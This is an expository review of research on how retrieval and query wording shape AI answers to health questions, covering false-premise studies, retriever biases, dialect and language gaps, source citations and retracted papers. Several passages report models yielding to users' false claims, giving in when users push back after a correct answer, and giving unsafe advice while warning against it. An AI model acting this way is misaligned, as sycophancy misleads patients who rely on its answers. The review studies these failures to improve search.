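### Yielding without a search

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured that effect with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim at five strengths:

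- a neutral question
- a question that tentatively suggests the claim is true
- a question that assumes there is evidence for it
- a request for an article supporting it
- a demand for such an article with citations

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average. For the demands, the range was 37% to 70%. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. However, the two strongest wordings partly test whether a model follows instructions, since it may write one-sided text because the user ordered it.

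Real patients' questions are longer, and their false premises are harder to spot. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum, all of which verified clinicians had responded to by correcting the premise instead of answering the question as asked. In a typical case, a woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe asks how to remove a splinter. She needs someone to examine the toe in person, so instructions for removing the splinter could harm her.

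Sambara and colleagues tested five models on 100 of these questions. They recorded whether the model corrected a false premise and, separately, whether it still gave advice based on that premise. They then repeated the test with five retrieved passages added to each question. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Model | Corrected a premise | Same, with retrieval | Still gave the advice | Same, with retrieval |
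|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 75 | 73 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 69 | 60 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 43 | 74 | 52 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71 | 36 | 74 | 43 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72 | 67 | 80 | 63 |

Models often warned the patient not to touch the splinter and then explained how to take it out. In every model, retrieval made the unsafe advice less common, but it also made corrections less common. Corrections may have become rarer because passages about splinters keep the model on that subject, and few of them deal with a patient who is asking the wrong question.

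Users can also push back after the model has answered. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, using 500 medical questions, each paired with a false claim. When the claim was part of the first message, the models gave in to it 2.5% of the time. When the user raised it after a correct answer, they gave in 7% of the time, and 9% if the user claimed to be a physician. Adding made-up sources made the models more likely to give in when the sources came in the first message, but less likely when they came later.

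Grounding, or supplying the model with verified information, lowered the rate of sycophancy from 3.7% to 1.3% when the false claim came first, and from 7.8% to 6.3% when it came as a challenge. But Ping and colleagues simulated retrieval by putting the verified answer into the model's instructions. A real search may miss the right page or return several conflicting ones, and the user's false claim may slant the query. Real retrieval is therefore likely to help less.

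These rates are far lower than those in the other two tests. Sycophancy varied more between questions than between models, so the choice of questions may explain much of the gap.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), Yun, Kapoor and colleagues came closer to a realistic search. They gave eight models abstracts of clinical trials and asked questions in opposite forms, such as how effective or how ineffective a treatment is. Both forms came with the same abstracts, so the wording could affect only how the model used them. Pairs of answers to oppositely worded questions agreed about the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for pairs of answers to the same question asked twice.

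The wording therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, while almost a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when nothing had changed. The effect was larger in conversations where the user pressed one view over four messages, with agreement at 70.7% for opposite views and 78.4% for the same view. Using plain rather than technical language made no detectable difference, but the two might retrieve different documents in a live search.

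### Broadening the search

The simplest remedy, asking users to search more carefully, doesn't work very well. When Leung and Urminsky prompted people to run a second search, their final beliefs were tied just as closely to their original ones, though this study had only 130 participants. But asking people beforehand how the opposite search term might have changed their view roughly halved the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

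Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that changed the results without any effort from the user. It alternated results for the person's own term with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who used it rated caffeine at 4.72, compared with 4.22 for those who saw only results for their own term. Those who saw the mixed results found them just as useful and relevant. A chatbot instructed to give a balanced answer had a similar effect on beliefs about ageing and mental ability.

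These studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Caffeine has both risks and benefits, so results that cover both give a fair picture. But a search for the "pros and cons" of a treatment that doesn't work could bring up false arguments in its favour that a narrower search would have missed. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results can expose some users to more misinformation. For disputed treatments, "does it work" is probably a better neutral query than "benefits and risks", which assumes the treatment has benefits.

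A model can go beyond neutral wording and deliberately search for the opposite claim. Telling models to look for counter-evidence helped several of those Xiao and Yu tested, but it made MiniMax M2.5 less accurate. Jhaveri and colleagues found that developers can also train a model to look for counter-evidence. They found that this training carries over to other reasoning tasks, but whether it carries over to medical searches is an open question.

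### Queries aimed at reliable pages

In *Generating Effective Health-Related Queries for Promoting Reliable Search Results*, Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada (2025) had GPT-4 write a short narrative for each query, describing what the user probably wanted and what helpful and harmful pages would look like. GPT-4 then used the narrative to write five alternative queries. For example, "magnetic wrist straps arthritis" became "scientific studies on magnetic wristbands for arthritis treatment".

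They scored each list of results by its similarity to an ideal list with the most helpful pages at the top and to a worst-case list with the most harmful pages at the top. A good search scores high on the first measure and low on the second. The table gives the scores for 50 health topics from 2022 with two retrievers: BM25, which matches words, and MiniLM, a neural model that reorders BM25's top 100 results.

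| Retriever and query | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, original query | 0.173 | 0.144 |
| BM25, rewritten without a narrative | 0.112 | 0.077 |
| BM25, rewritten with a narrative | 0.095 | 0.056 |
| MiniLM, original query | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| MiniLM, rewritten without a narrative | 0.191 | 0.138 |
| MiniLM, rewritten with a narrative | 0.189 | 0.135 |

With BM25, the new queries cut the harmful score by more than half, but they also cut the helpful score by almost half. With MiniLM, they changed the scores little, and rewriting with the narrative gave almost the same results as ordinary rewriting. On the 2020 topics, rewriting with a narrative improved MiniLM's helpful score more clearly, from 0.226 to 0.274, but ordinary rewriting did slightly better.

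Good rewrites are also hard to recognize by reading them. Changing "vitamin d asthma attacks" to "Scientific studies on vitamin D and asthma prevention" made the results worse. Another rewrite helped find useful pages, but it turned "birth control pill ovarian cysts treatment" into a question about how the pill treats ovarian cysts, which assumes that it does. The user's words did not clearly make that assumption.

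### Contrasting two hypotheses

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, borrowed a method from diagnosis, in which doctors consider similar conditions in order to exclude them. A model writes a description of the likely correct answer, *H*⁺, and one of the most plausible wrong answer, *H*⁻. The retriever then scores each document *d* by

S(*d*) = Sim(*d*, *H*⁺) − λ × Sim(*d*, *H*⁻)

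where Sim measures how closely two texts' vectors match and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1, and a general article scores 0.80 against the right answer and 0.75 against the wrong one. A more specific article scores 0.70 and 0.40. The general article matches the right answer better, but its total is only 0.05, while the specific one gets 0.30 and ranks first.

When the two hypotheses are very similar, the penalty can also remove evidence for the right answer. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested versions that shrink λ as the hypotheses become more alike. If λ fell to 0.1 in this example, the totals would be 0.725 and 0.66, and the general article would rank first again.

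Averaged over three sets of medical questions, the method with a fixed λ was more accurate than ordinary retrieval for all three answering models, with gains from 7 percentage points for Gemma 2 to 17 for Llama 3. But these were benchmark questions with the answer options supplied, and a much larger model wrote the hypotheses. A patient may instead ask a question while convinced of the wrong diagnosis. If the model adopts that belief as *H*⁺, the formula will rank documents that contradict it lower. For such questions, it may be safer to search for both hypotheses separately and keep the results of each.

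### The cost of challenging a sound question

A system could instead check the premises of each question before it answers. Sambara and colleagues asked models to identify any false assumptions first, which reduced unsafe advice by 1 percentage point for GPT-5 and 24 for Qwen3 but did not reliably produce more corrections. When they gave the models a list of the false assumptions that the clinicians had corrected, almost every answer contained a correction, but GPT-5 still gave the unsafe advice in 60% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%.

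Checking premises can also lead a model to wrongly challenge people whose questions are sound. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for catching false premises on four sets of questions, including one about cancer. Methods that caught more false premises tended to reject more true ones as well. On the cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 of 100 false premises but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. Without outside documents, it accepted 38 of the true ones, so searching did not solve the problem.

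How much this matters depends on how often questions contain false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues read 100 real chatbot questions on all subjects and found false presuppositions in about 13%. Gemini correctly judged 96% of false presuppositions but only 31% of true ones. At Wang's rate, and with one presupposition per question, it would be right about 39% of the time (0.13 × 96% + 0.87 × 31%), compared with 87% for a model that accepted every presupposition.

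In medicine, missing a false premise can lead to a dangerous treatment, whereas rejecting a true one may only annoy the user. With these figures, checking would be worthwhile if the first error did more than about five times as much harm as the second. That could easily be true for the woman with the injured toe, but not for someone asking how to store their tablets. False premises may also be more common in medicine than in general conversation, which would make checking more worthwhile.

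## What ranking by similarity favours

A well-worded query can still return poor results, because most retrievers rank documents by how similar they are to the query, not by whether they are true. Keyword retrievers measure similarity by counting shared words, while dense retrievers compare vectors.

### Counting shared words

BM25, the standard keyword method, goes through the words *t* of a query *q* and adds up a score for each one in document *d*:

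score(*q*, *d*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* / [*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*L*ₐ)]

Here *f* is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length and *L*ₐ is the average length in the collection. IDF(*t*), the inverse document frequency, is log(*N*/*n*ₜ), where *N* is the number of documents and *n*ₜ is the number that contain *t*, so rare words count for more than common ones. Repeating a word raises the score, but by less each time. The constant *k*₁ sets how quickly the gain from repetition levels off, and *b* sets how much the formula penalises long documents.

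For example, *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, lists the query "put ice on a burn" with the verdict that ice is unhelpful. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages, of which 20 contain "ice" and 50 contain "burn", and the software ignores the query's other words. One invented page tells readers four times to put ice on a burn. Another tells them to use cool running water, and says once that ice can make a burn worse. Both pages are of average length, and *k*₁ is 0.9.

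The two IDFs are 3.91 and 3.00, which add up to 6.91. The false page scores 6.91 × 4/4.9 = 5.64, and the sound page scores 6.91 × 1/1.9 = 3.64. Adding "never" before each "put ice on a burn" would reverse the false page's advice but barely change its score, because "never" isn't in the query and makes the page only slightly longer.

### Comparing vectors

A dense retriever usually scores a document by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

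cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors often have a thousand numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the query is (4, 3), the false page is (8, 5) and the sound page is (3, 6), the false page scores 0.996 and the sound page 0.894, so the false page ranks first again.

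Dense retrieval can match a question about burns to a page about scalds, a match BM25 would miss. But a page that recommends ice and a page that warns against it may have similar vectors because they cover the same subject. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, make the same point about a clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on one topic.

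Developers often train dense retrievers on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. This teaches the retriever to give high scores to passages of that kind, and it favours true passages only to the extent that the marked ones were true.

### Short, repetitive and fluent pages

Other features of a page can raise its score without making it more useful. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 250 general-knowledge questions and pairs of documents that differed in one respect. Retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, put the key sentence first, repeated the name in the question or spelled it exactly as the question did. Most also scored a document higher when it contained the answer, but that effect was often weaker.

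Fayyaz and colleagues then combined these features in a test with two documents. One repeated the name from the question but didn't answer it. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Eight retrievers chose the document with the answer between 0.4% and 8% of the time. When the researchers added a false answer to the repetitive document, the retrievers chose that document every time, and GPT-4o answered less accurately with it than with no document. The test is harsher than ordinary search, because few real pages surround an answer with sentences from a different article. But a long guideline with one sentence on the patient's problem has some of the same disadvantages against a short page that repeats the patient's words.

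A dense retriever is built on a language model, and what that model learned in training can also affect the ranking. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that eight retrievers ranked passages higher if they named the answer the underlying model already rated as likely, even when the passages made the wrong claim about that answer. The tests used general facts, but if the same thing happens in medicine, a retriever trained when one drug was the standard treatment may rank pages about it above pages about its replacement.

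Retrievers may also favour machine-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human passages with machine-written versions of the same meaning. They compared the two types' shares of the top five results, giving more weight to higher places. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the machine-written versions in every collection, though not always by a statistically clear margin. On TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research, these five gave machine-written passages between 57% and 67% of the weighted places. Results varied among general-purpose retrievers, which are trained on a wider mix of data. On the same collection, one gave machine-written passages 62%, while another split the places almost evenly.

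To test whether training on relevance labels was responsible, Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had not learned from such labels and trained them on a large labelled set. All three shifted towards machine-written text. One, SimCSE, went from favouring human passages on TREC-COVID to favouring machine-written ones. The likely reason is that the passages people had marked as relevant tended to be more fluent and predictable than the rest, as machine-written text is. A measure of the text's unpredictability correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores (about −0.02 to −0.03), so other features of style probably matter too.

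These versions kept the meaning of the originals, so the experiment shows a preference for a style rather than for falsehood. But that preference would give a fluent, machine-written page of false advice an advantage over a clumsily written page of good advice. Choosing different training examples reduced the preference, as did removing part of the vectors after training.

### Health questions in African American Language

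If retrievers favour documents that resemble the query, people whose writing differs from that of medical documents may get worse results. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, compared health questions in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, with questions in what they call White Mainstream English. They tested BM25 and five dense retrievers on 112,165 replies from doctors on HealthCareMagic, a site where patients send in questions. For each question, the retriever had to find the reply that the patient had received.

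The score was mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If the right reply to question *i* appears at rank *r*ᵢ, then for *n* questions

MRR = (1/*n*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ)

If the replies to three questions rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, their mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. A fall from 1st to 2nd place lowers a question's score by 0.5, while a fall from 50th to 100th lowers it by only 0.01.

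Tang and colleagues used two sets of questions. For the first, software rewrote each of 4,999 mainstream English questions three times with features of AAL. For the second, they used a classifier to pick out 647 real questions with features of AAL and compared these with 659 real questions in mainstream English. The first two columns of figures show how much lower MRR was for the AAL questions. The last column shows how much MRR rose when GPT-5-mini translated the 647 real questions into mainstream English before the search.

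| Retriever | Gap, rewritten questions | Gap, real questions | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

Every retriever did worse on the AAL questions, and only BGE-large's gap on real questions could easily be due to chance. A gap of 0.05 would result if the right reply dropped from first to second place for one question in ten.

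The first set of gaps is probably too large because the rewriting software made mistakes that are not features of AAL, such as changing "I" to "she" and garbling some words. Some of the second set may come from the subject of the questions rather than the dialect, because the real questions came from different patients with different problems, and words such as "periods" and "baby" were more common in the AAL group.

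The translation test helps to separate these explanations because each question keeps its subject. BGE-large, Llama-Nemotron and BM25 improved, which suggests that the wording had hurt them, although translation may also have corrected ordinary typing errors. The other three retrievers did not improve, either because the translations lost medical details or because dialect caused little of their gap on real questions. Tang and colleagues estimate that any penalty from natural AAL is at most about 0.015 for these three.

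They also tested whether vocabulary explained the gaps. They scored each word by how much more often one group used it, added up the scores in each question, and estimated the gap that would remain between two versions with equal totals. For the rewritten questions, almost all of the gap remained. Llama-Nemotron's, for example, fell only from 0.051 to 0.046. In a second test, simple classifiers could distinguish the two dialects almost perfectly from the vectors of the four open-weight retrievers. In most stages of processing, those vectors also held more information about dialect than the individual words did.

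The tests suggest that a general difference in vocabulary is not the whole explanation, but they don't rule out the effect of particular words. BM25 uses only words, so its gap must come from them, yet the gap was still 0.024 after the adjustment. A total score for each question can miss a respelled symptom that no longer matches the doctor's spelling. The classifiers show that the vectors contain information about dialect, but not that this information changes the ranking.

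The MRR test counts only one reply as correct, though another doctor's reply might have answered the question equally well. It therefore can't show how often AAL speakers would receive worse medical advice.

### Questions in other languages

The gaps between languages can be much larger. In *MMed-Bench-IR*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) translated 340 English biomedical questions into five languages and used them to search 80,049 English passages. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the results.

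| Retriever | English | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.518 | 0.082 | 0.063 | 0.036 |
| SapBERT | 0.818 | 0.452 | 0.056 | 0.095 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.679 | 0.620 |
| BGE-M3 with reranking | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.715 |

BM25 fails because a Spanish question shares few words with an English passage. SapBERT is a specialist medical model trained mainly on English, and its medical training did not help it with Japanese. BGE-M3 is a general model trained on many languages. In the last row, a second model reads the question with each of the top 30 passages and reorders the passages. This narrows the gap further but takes more computing.

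Some of the remaining gap comes from translation errors in the test questions. In an audit of 50 questions per language, only 80% of the Japanese translations and 78% of the Chinese ones kept the medical meaning, compared with 100% of the Spanish ones. Questions written by native speakers might get better results.

Retrievers also have less to search in languages other than English. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) collected about 33,900 medical pages from the English Wikipedia, but only 12,900 from the Spanish and 11,000 from the Italian. They found the Spanish and Italian pages through links from the English ones, so they would have missed any without an English version.

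Searching in English can help when the user asks in another language. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that English web pages were the most useful source for questions in widely used languages such as Spanish and French. For Basque and Kazakh, searching in both English and the user's language worked best. However, English pages may describe drugs, guidelines or services that differ from those in the user's country.

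### Results that say treatments work

Researchers found bias in health search results long before chatbots used them. White and Hassan (2014), in *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, compared a major search engine's results with authoritative medical evidence on whether treatments work. They found bias in the pages the engine had indexed, in some of its ranking signals and in particular query terms. On average, about 81% of the top ten results said the treatment helped, 12% were inconclusive and 7% said it did not. Many treatments do work, but the results were more favourable than the medical evidence.

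Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, tested how a slant in search results affects readers. Sixty people, most of them university students, judged whether each of ten treatments, five that worked and five that did not, was helpful, unhelpful or of uncertain value. For eight of the treatments, they saw a page of ten search results, with either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse. For the other two, they saw no results.

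Participants were right 43% of the time without results, 65% with mostly correct results and 23% with mostly incorrect ones. Searching could therefore leave them worse off than not searching. When most results were correct, accuracy was 70% if a correct result came first and 59% if the top two were incorrect, though that difference could be due to chance. (Order can also mislead AI agents, as Xiao and Yu's experiments showed.)

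The participants could not write their own queries, though doing so might have helped them find better results. In *Evaluating the Ability of Commercial Search Engines to Help People* (2023), Setayesh Ghajar repeated the experiment with live results from Google and Bing. Searching raised accuracy from 49% to 85% for treatments that work, but only from 29% to 33% for treatments that don't. Many users of search-augmented models never see the list of results, so they depend on the model to detect any bias in it.

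### Scoring helpful and harmful pages separately

Ordinary measures of search quality are based on relevance, so a retriever can score well by finding relevant pages that contain false advice. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set up a track on health misinformation to address this. In 2021, participating teams searched a collection of more than a billion web pages for answers to questions about treatments.

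Assessors rated pages for usefulness, for whether they supported the treatment, and for credibility. Clarke and colleagues combined these ratings with the medical evidence on each treatment to score every page from 12 to −3. A very useful, correct and highly credible page gets 12, and a useless page gets 0. Incorrect pages get negative scores because false advice is worse than an irrelevant page. The lowest score, −3, goes to incorrect pages from highly credible sources, which readers are most likely to believe.

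The positive values define the ideal list used for the helpful score, and the negative values define the worst-case list used for the harmful score. Carrera and colleagues also used these scores. The table shows averages over 32 questions.

| Method | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| BM25, then a neural model reranks by relevance | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| BM25 on a collection chosen for credibility | 0.164 | 0.123 |
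| Models for usefulness, support and credibility combined | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| Reranking by relevance and by agreement with the known answer | 0.298 | 0.040 |

BM25's results resembled the harmful list slightly more than the helpful one. Reranking by relevance brought up more helpful pages but also slightly more harmful ones, as one would expect from a better relevance score that doesn't account for whether a page is true.

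The last method did far better, but a person had first rewritten each question to match the correct answer. The result shows how much ranking could improve if the question already stated whether the treatment works, but in real use that is usually what the person is trying to find out. Using an answer from what a model learned in training might bring some of the same benefit, but it would rank correct pages lower when the model was wrong or out of date.

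### Ranking by credibility

It is more practical to estimate how credible a source is than to decide whether each claim is true. In the TREC results, restricting BM25 to a more credible collection improved both the helpful and harmful scores. But such methods can also remove good pages. Another run by the University of Geneva team, which built the combined method in the table, cut the harmful score to 0.076, about half that of BM25, but also lowered the helpful score from 0.122 to 0.104.

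Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon took 120 health documents and multiplied each one's cosine similarity by a weight for its type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They chose the weights by judgement rather than estimating them from data. Under this rule, a journal article with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.475 and ranks above a blog post with a similarity of 0.90, which scores 0.45, even if the blog post is accurate and answers the question better.

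Over ten questions, the share of the top five results on the right topic rose from 48% under ordinary ranking to 72% with the weights. The collection also contained ten false documents, all labelled as AI-generated or written by users. These took 16 of the 50 top places under ordinary ranking and 14 with the weights, and for two questions their number rose from one to two. The overall drop may have been so small because the collection had few other documents on each topic to replace them. With only ten questions, the result could easily differ in another collection.

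The false documents in that test also carried accurate source labels. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that false documents labelled as a more credible type of source were harder to keep out. On the open web, software has to infer the type of source, and a seller can make a page look like a journal article.

Even an accurate label describes the source, not the claim. Giving peer-reviewed sources more weight would have favoured the overly positive published trials of antidepressants over the regulator's records. *META-RAG* (2025) goes further by reordering medical studies by their reliability, their agreement with other studies and how well they apply to the patient. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026) proposes ranking documents by how many verified claims they contain for their length. The score would then come closer to measuring truth, but the system would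 first have to verify the claims, and any errors would carry over into the ranking.

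## Which sources medical answers rest on

A retriever can only rank the documents it can reach. On the open web, these include pages from hospitals and health agencies, but also advertisements for private clinics, videos, news stories and campaign material. The medical literature has editors and peer reviewers, but it has problems too. Many negative trials are never published, retracted papers stay in circulation, old guidelines remain available alongside their replacements, and paywalls often limit the retriever to the abstract.

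Most of the evidence about sources comes from counting the links in answers. A model can attach a link it didn't use, so these counts show which sources systems link to, but only roughly which sources the answers are based on.

### Clinics that sell the treatment

Researchers are testing stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell, as treatments for many diseases. Some private clinics already sell them for conditions without a confirmed benefit. Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, led a study in the BMJ journal *Connections Digital Health & AI* of how often chatbots link to these clinics.

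According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), a research team asked six chatbots about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Typical questions were "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and "Are stem cells good for autism?" The team ran 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, and the answers contained 5,025 links, about nine per answer. Businesses selling treatments to consumers accounted for 23.4% of the links, but the share varied widely.

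| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Research institutions received 49.1% of all the links, news media 11.9%, community organisations 9.7%, and government and other public bodies 3.7%. Sellers received about six times as many links as public bodies.

All six chatbots could search the same web, so a share as large as Llama's was avoidable. The difference could come from the search engine and its filters or from the model's choice of what to cite, and the counts don't separate these causes. The questions probably mattered too, because the published examples all name stem cells and ask whether they work, and a clinic's sales page is likely to use the same words. A parent who asked how to support an autistic child would probably see fewer stem-cell clinics.

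Some of the businesses didn't sell stem cells. Of the for-profit links, 17.3% (about 200) led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions mentioned. Snyder's team believes these clinics wrote pages about stem cells just to appear in searches on the subject.

The counts don't measure how many answers recommended the treatment, because a chatbot can link to a clinic while warning readers about it. Snyder worries that the link makes a claim look like settled fact from a reputable source. Clinics' pages tend to exaggerate benefits, play down risks and imitate the language of research, so a reader who follows the link may end up more convinced of the claim.

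Conventional search had the same problem earlier. The 2024 blog post *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far*, from a site specializing in stem cells, complained that Google had for years ranked clinics' websites as high as or higher than those of the US National Institutes of Health and universities. A chatbot that relies on a search engine can inherit such a ranking.

### YouTube in Google's health summaries

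The largest count of sources for health answers comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for getting websites to appear higher in search results. In December 2025 it ran 50,807 German-language health searches from Berlin and recorded 465,823 citations in Google's AI Overviews. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) lists the five websites cited most often.

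| Website | Type | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Video platform | 20,621 | 4.43% |
| ndr.de | Public broadcaster | 14,158 | 3.04% |
| msdmanuals.com | Medical reference work | 9,711 | 2.08% |
| netdoktor.de | Consumer health site | 7,519 | 1.61% |
| praktischarzt.de | Job site for doctors | 7,145 | 1.53% |

SE Ranking has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells software that tracks which sites AI Overviews cite. Deda recommends the software in the same article. The finding that only 36% of the cited pages appeared in Google's ordinary top ten for the same search gives website owners a reason to buy it. Deda also overstates one comparison, saying YouTube had 3.5 times as many citations as netdoktor.de when the counts give a ratio of about 2.7.

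*Google AI Overviews cite YouTube more than any medical site* reports that Google has called its summaries "reliable" and said that they cite reputable sources such as the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*, Google responded to the German count by saying that AI Overviews aim to show high-quality content from reputable sources in any format, and that health authorities and licensed professionals publish on YouTube too. eWeek adds that results from German searches in Germany may not hold elsewhere.

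*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026), a later noncommercial study, collected 1,920 responses to health queries from Google and its Chinese counterpart Baidu across 12 countries. On Google in the US, YouTube was again the most cited source, ahead of the Mayo Clinic, the CDC and the World Health Organization.

Alphabet owns both Google and YouTube, and Zha and Chang see a tendency for search companies to favour their own sites. Several Baidu sites were also near the top of Baidu's list, although an independent medical site, Bohe, came first. In the German data, YouTube ranked first among AI citations but only eleventh among ordinary results, which fits the idea that Google favours its own sites. But Deda left out the video boxes that Google shows among its results, so the count understates how often an ordinary search leads to YouTube. The gap could also arise if spoken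 explanations are easy for Google's system to summarise.

The mix of sources differs between companies and can change quickly. *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less* (Goodwin, 2026) describes a count of citations across all subjects by Semrush, another firm that sells search-marketing tools. YouTube was the most cited social media site in Google's AI Overviews, while Reddit, a discussion forum, was the most cited in ChatGPT.

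### Why a domain count doesn't measure accuracy

YouTube was the most cited source in Germany, with 4.43% of citations. It ranks high partly because thousands of publishers share its web address, while each hospital has its own. If fifty hospitals each received 1% of the citations, they would supply half of the total, but YouTube would still rank first.

It is also hard to tell from the address who made a video. Of the 25 most-cited videos in the German data, 24 came from medical channels, such as those run by hospitals and health organisations. But these 25 make up less than 1% of the YouTube links, and the rest could be worse. In Zha and Chang's data, the leading channel was Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, with 53 citations. The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel with no health credentials, had 20.

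SE Ranking also sorted all the citations by type of organisation. It put 34.45% in a "more reliable" group and the other 65.55% in a less reliable one. The more reliable group includes private clinics and online pharmacies, so a clinic selling unproven stem-cell treatments might be rated above a hospital's YouTube video.

Academic research and medical journals received 0.48% of the German citations, and government institutions of all countries together received 0.74%. These low shares don't show that the answers were poor. Most journal articles are in English and written for specialists, so a German patient may learn more from a charity's plain-language summary of the same trials.

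Findings about source quality can also depend on how researchers rate credibility. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches on all subjects and gave each website a numerical credibility score. The sites in AI Overviews scored higher than those on the first page of ordinary results. An earlier study that sorted sites into broad categories had found the opposite. Broad categories can group a careful newspaper with a partisan outlet. Numerical scores avoid this problem, but neither method rates the specific page an answer used.

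Xu and colleagues also checked the summaries' claims against the cited pages. The pages did not support 11% of the claims, and this was only weakly related to how credible the sources were. Citing hospital websites instead of YouTube might therefore leave many of these errors in place.

Source counts can still help predict the direction of errors, since answers that draw on sellers' pages will probably err in favour of buying.

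### What the medical literature leaves out

Restricting a search to medical journals removes most sales pages, but it can't recover trials that the journals never published, such as many negative antidepressant trials. Regulators' reviews and trial registries can fill part of this gap, but no retriever will find a result that a company never filed anywhere.

A system may also be unable to read the trials that were published. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026), 30–50% of published studies are open access or otherwise publicly available, and chatbots' scientific content typically comes from these. For the others, a model may have only the abstract, which usually gives the main result but often has no room for the full list of side effects or the reasons patients dropped out. An answer based on the abstract could report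 a drug's benefit correctly but omit that a fifth of the patients stopped taking it.

Retrievers can also have trouble telling a superseded guideline from its replacement, because most of the wording usually stays the same when a medical society revises a guideline. If a new edition halves the recommended dose of a drug and changes nothing else in the passage, the old and new passages will have almost identical vectors, so similarity scores won't reliably rank the new one higher. Sorting by date helps if the software records the date of each edition, but it can put the old edition first if another website copied it last month and the software uses the copy's date.

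### Retracted papers

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, usually because of serious error or misconduct. The paper normally stays online with a notice attached, but copies elsewhere may not have one.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers. Ten were the most cited on record and five were recent retractions. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of its topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why. The second column shows the number of papers for which a tool got all five answers right. The third shows the number of papers that a tool included in its overview or list of articles without a warning.

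| Tool | All five right, of 15 | Included without warning, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
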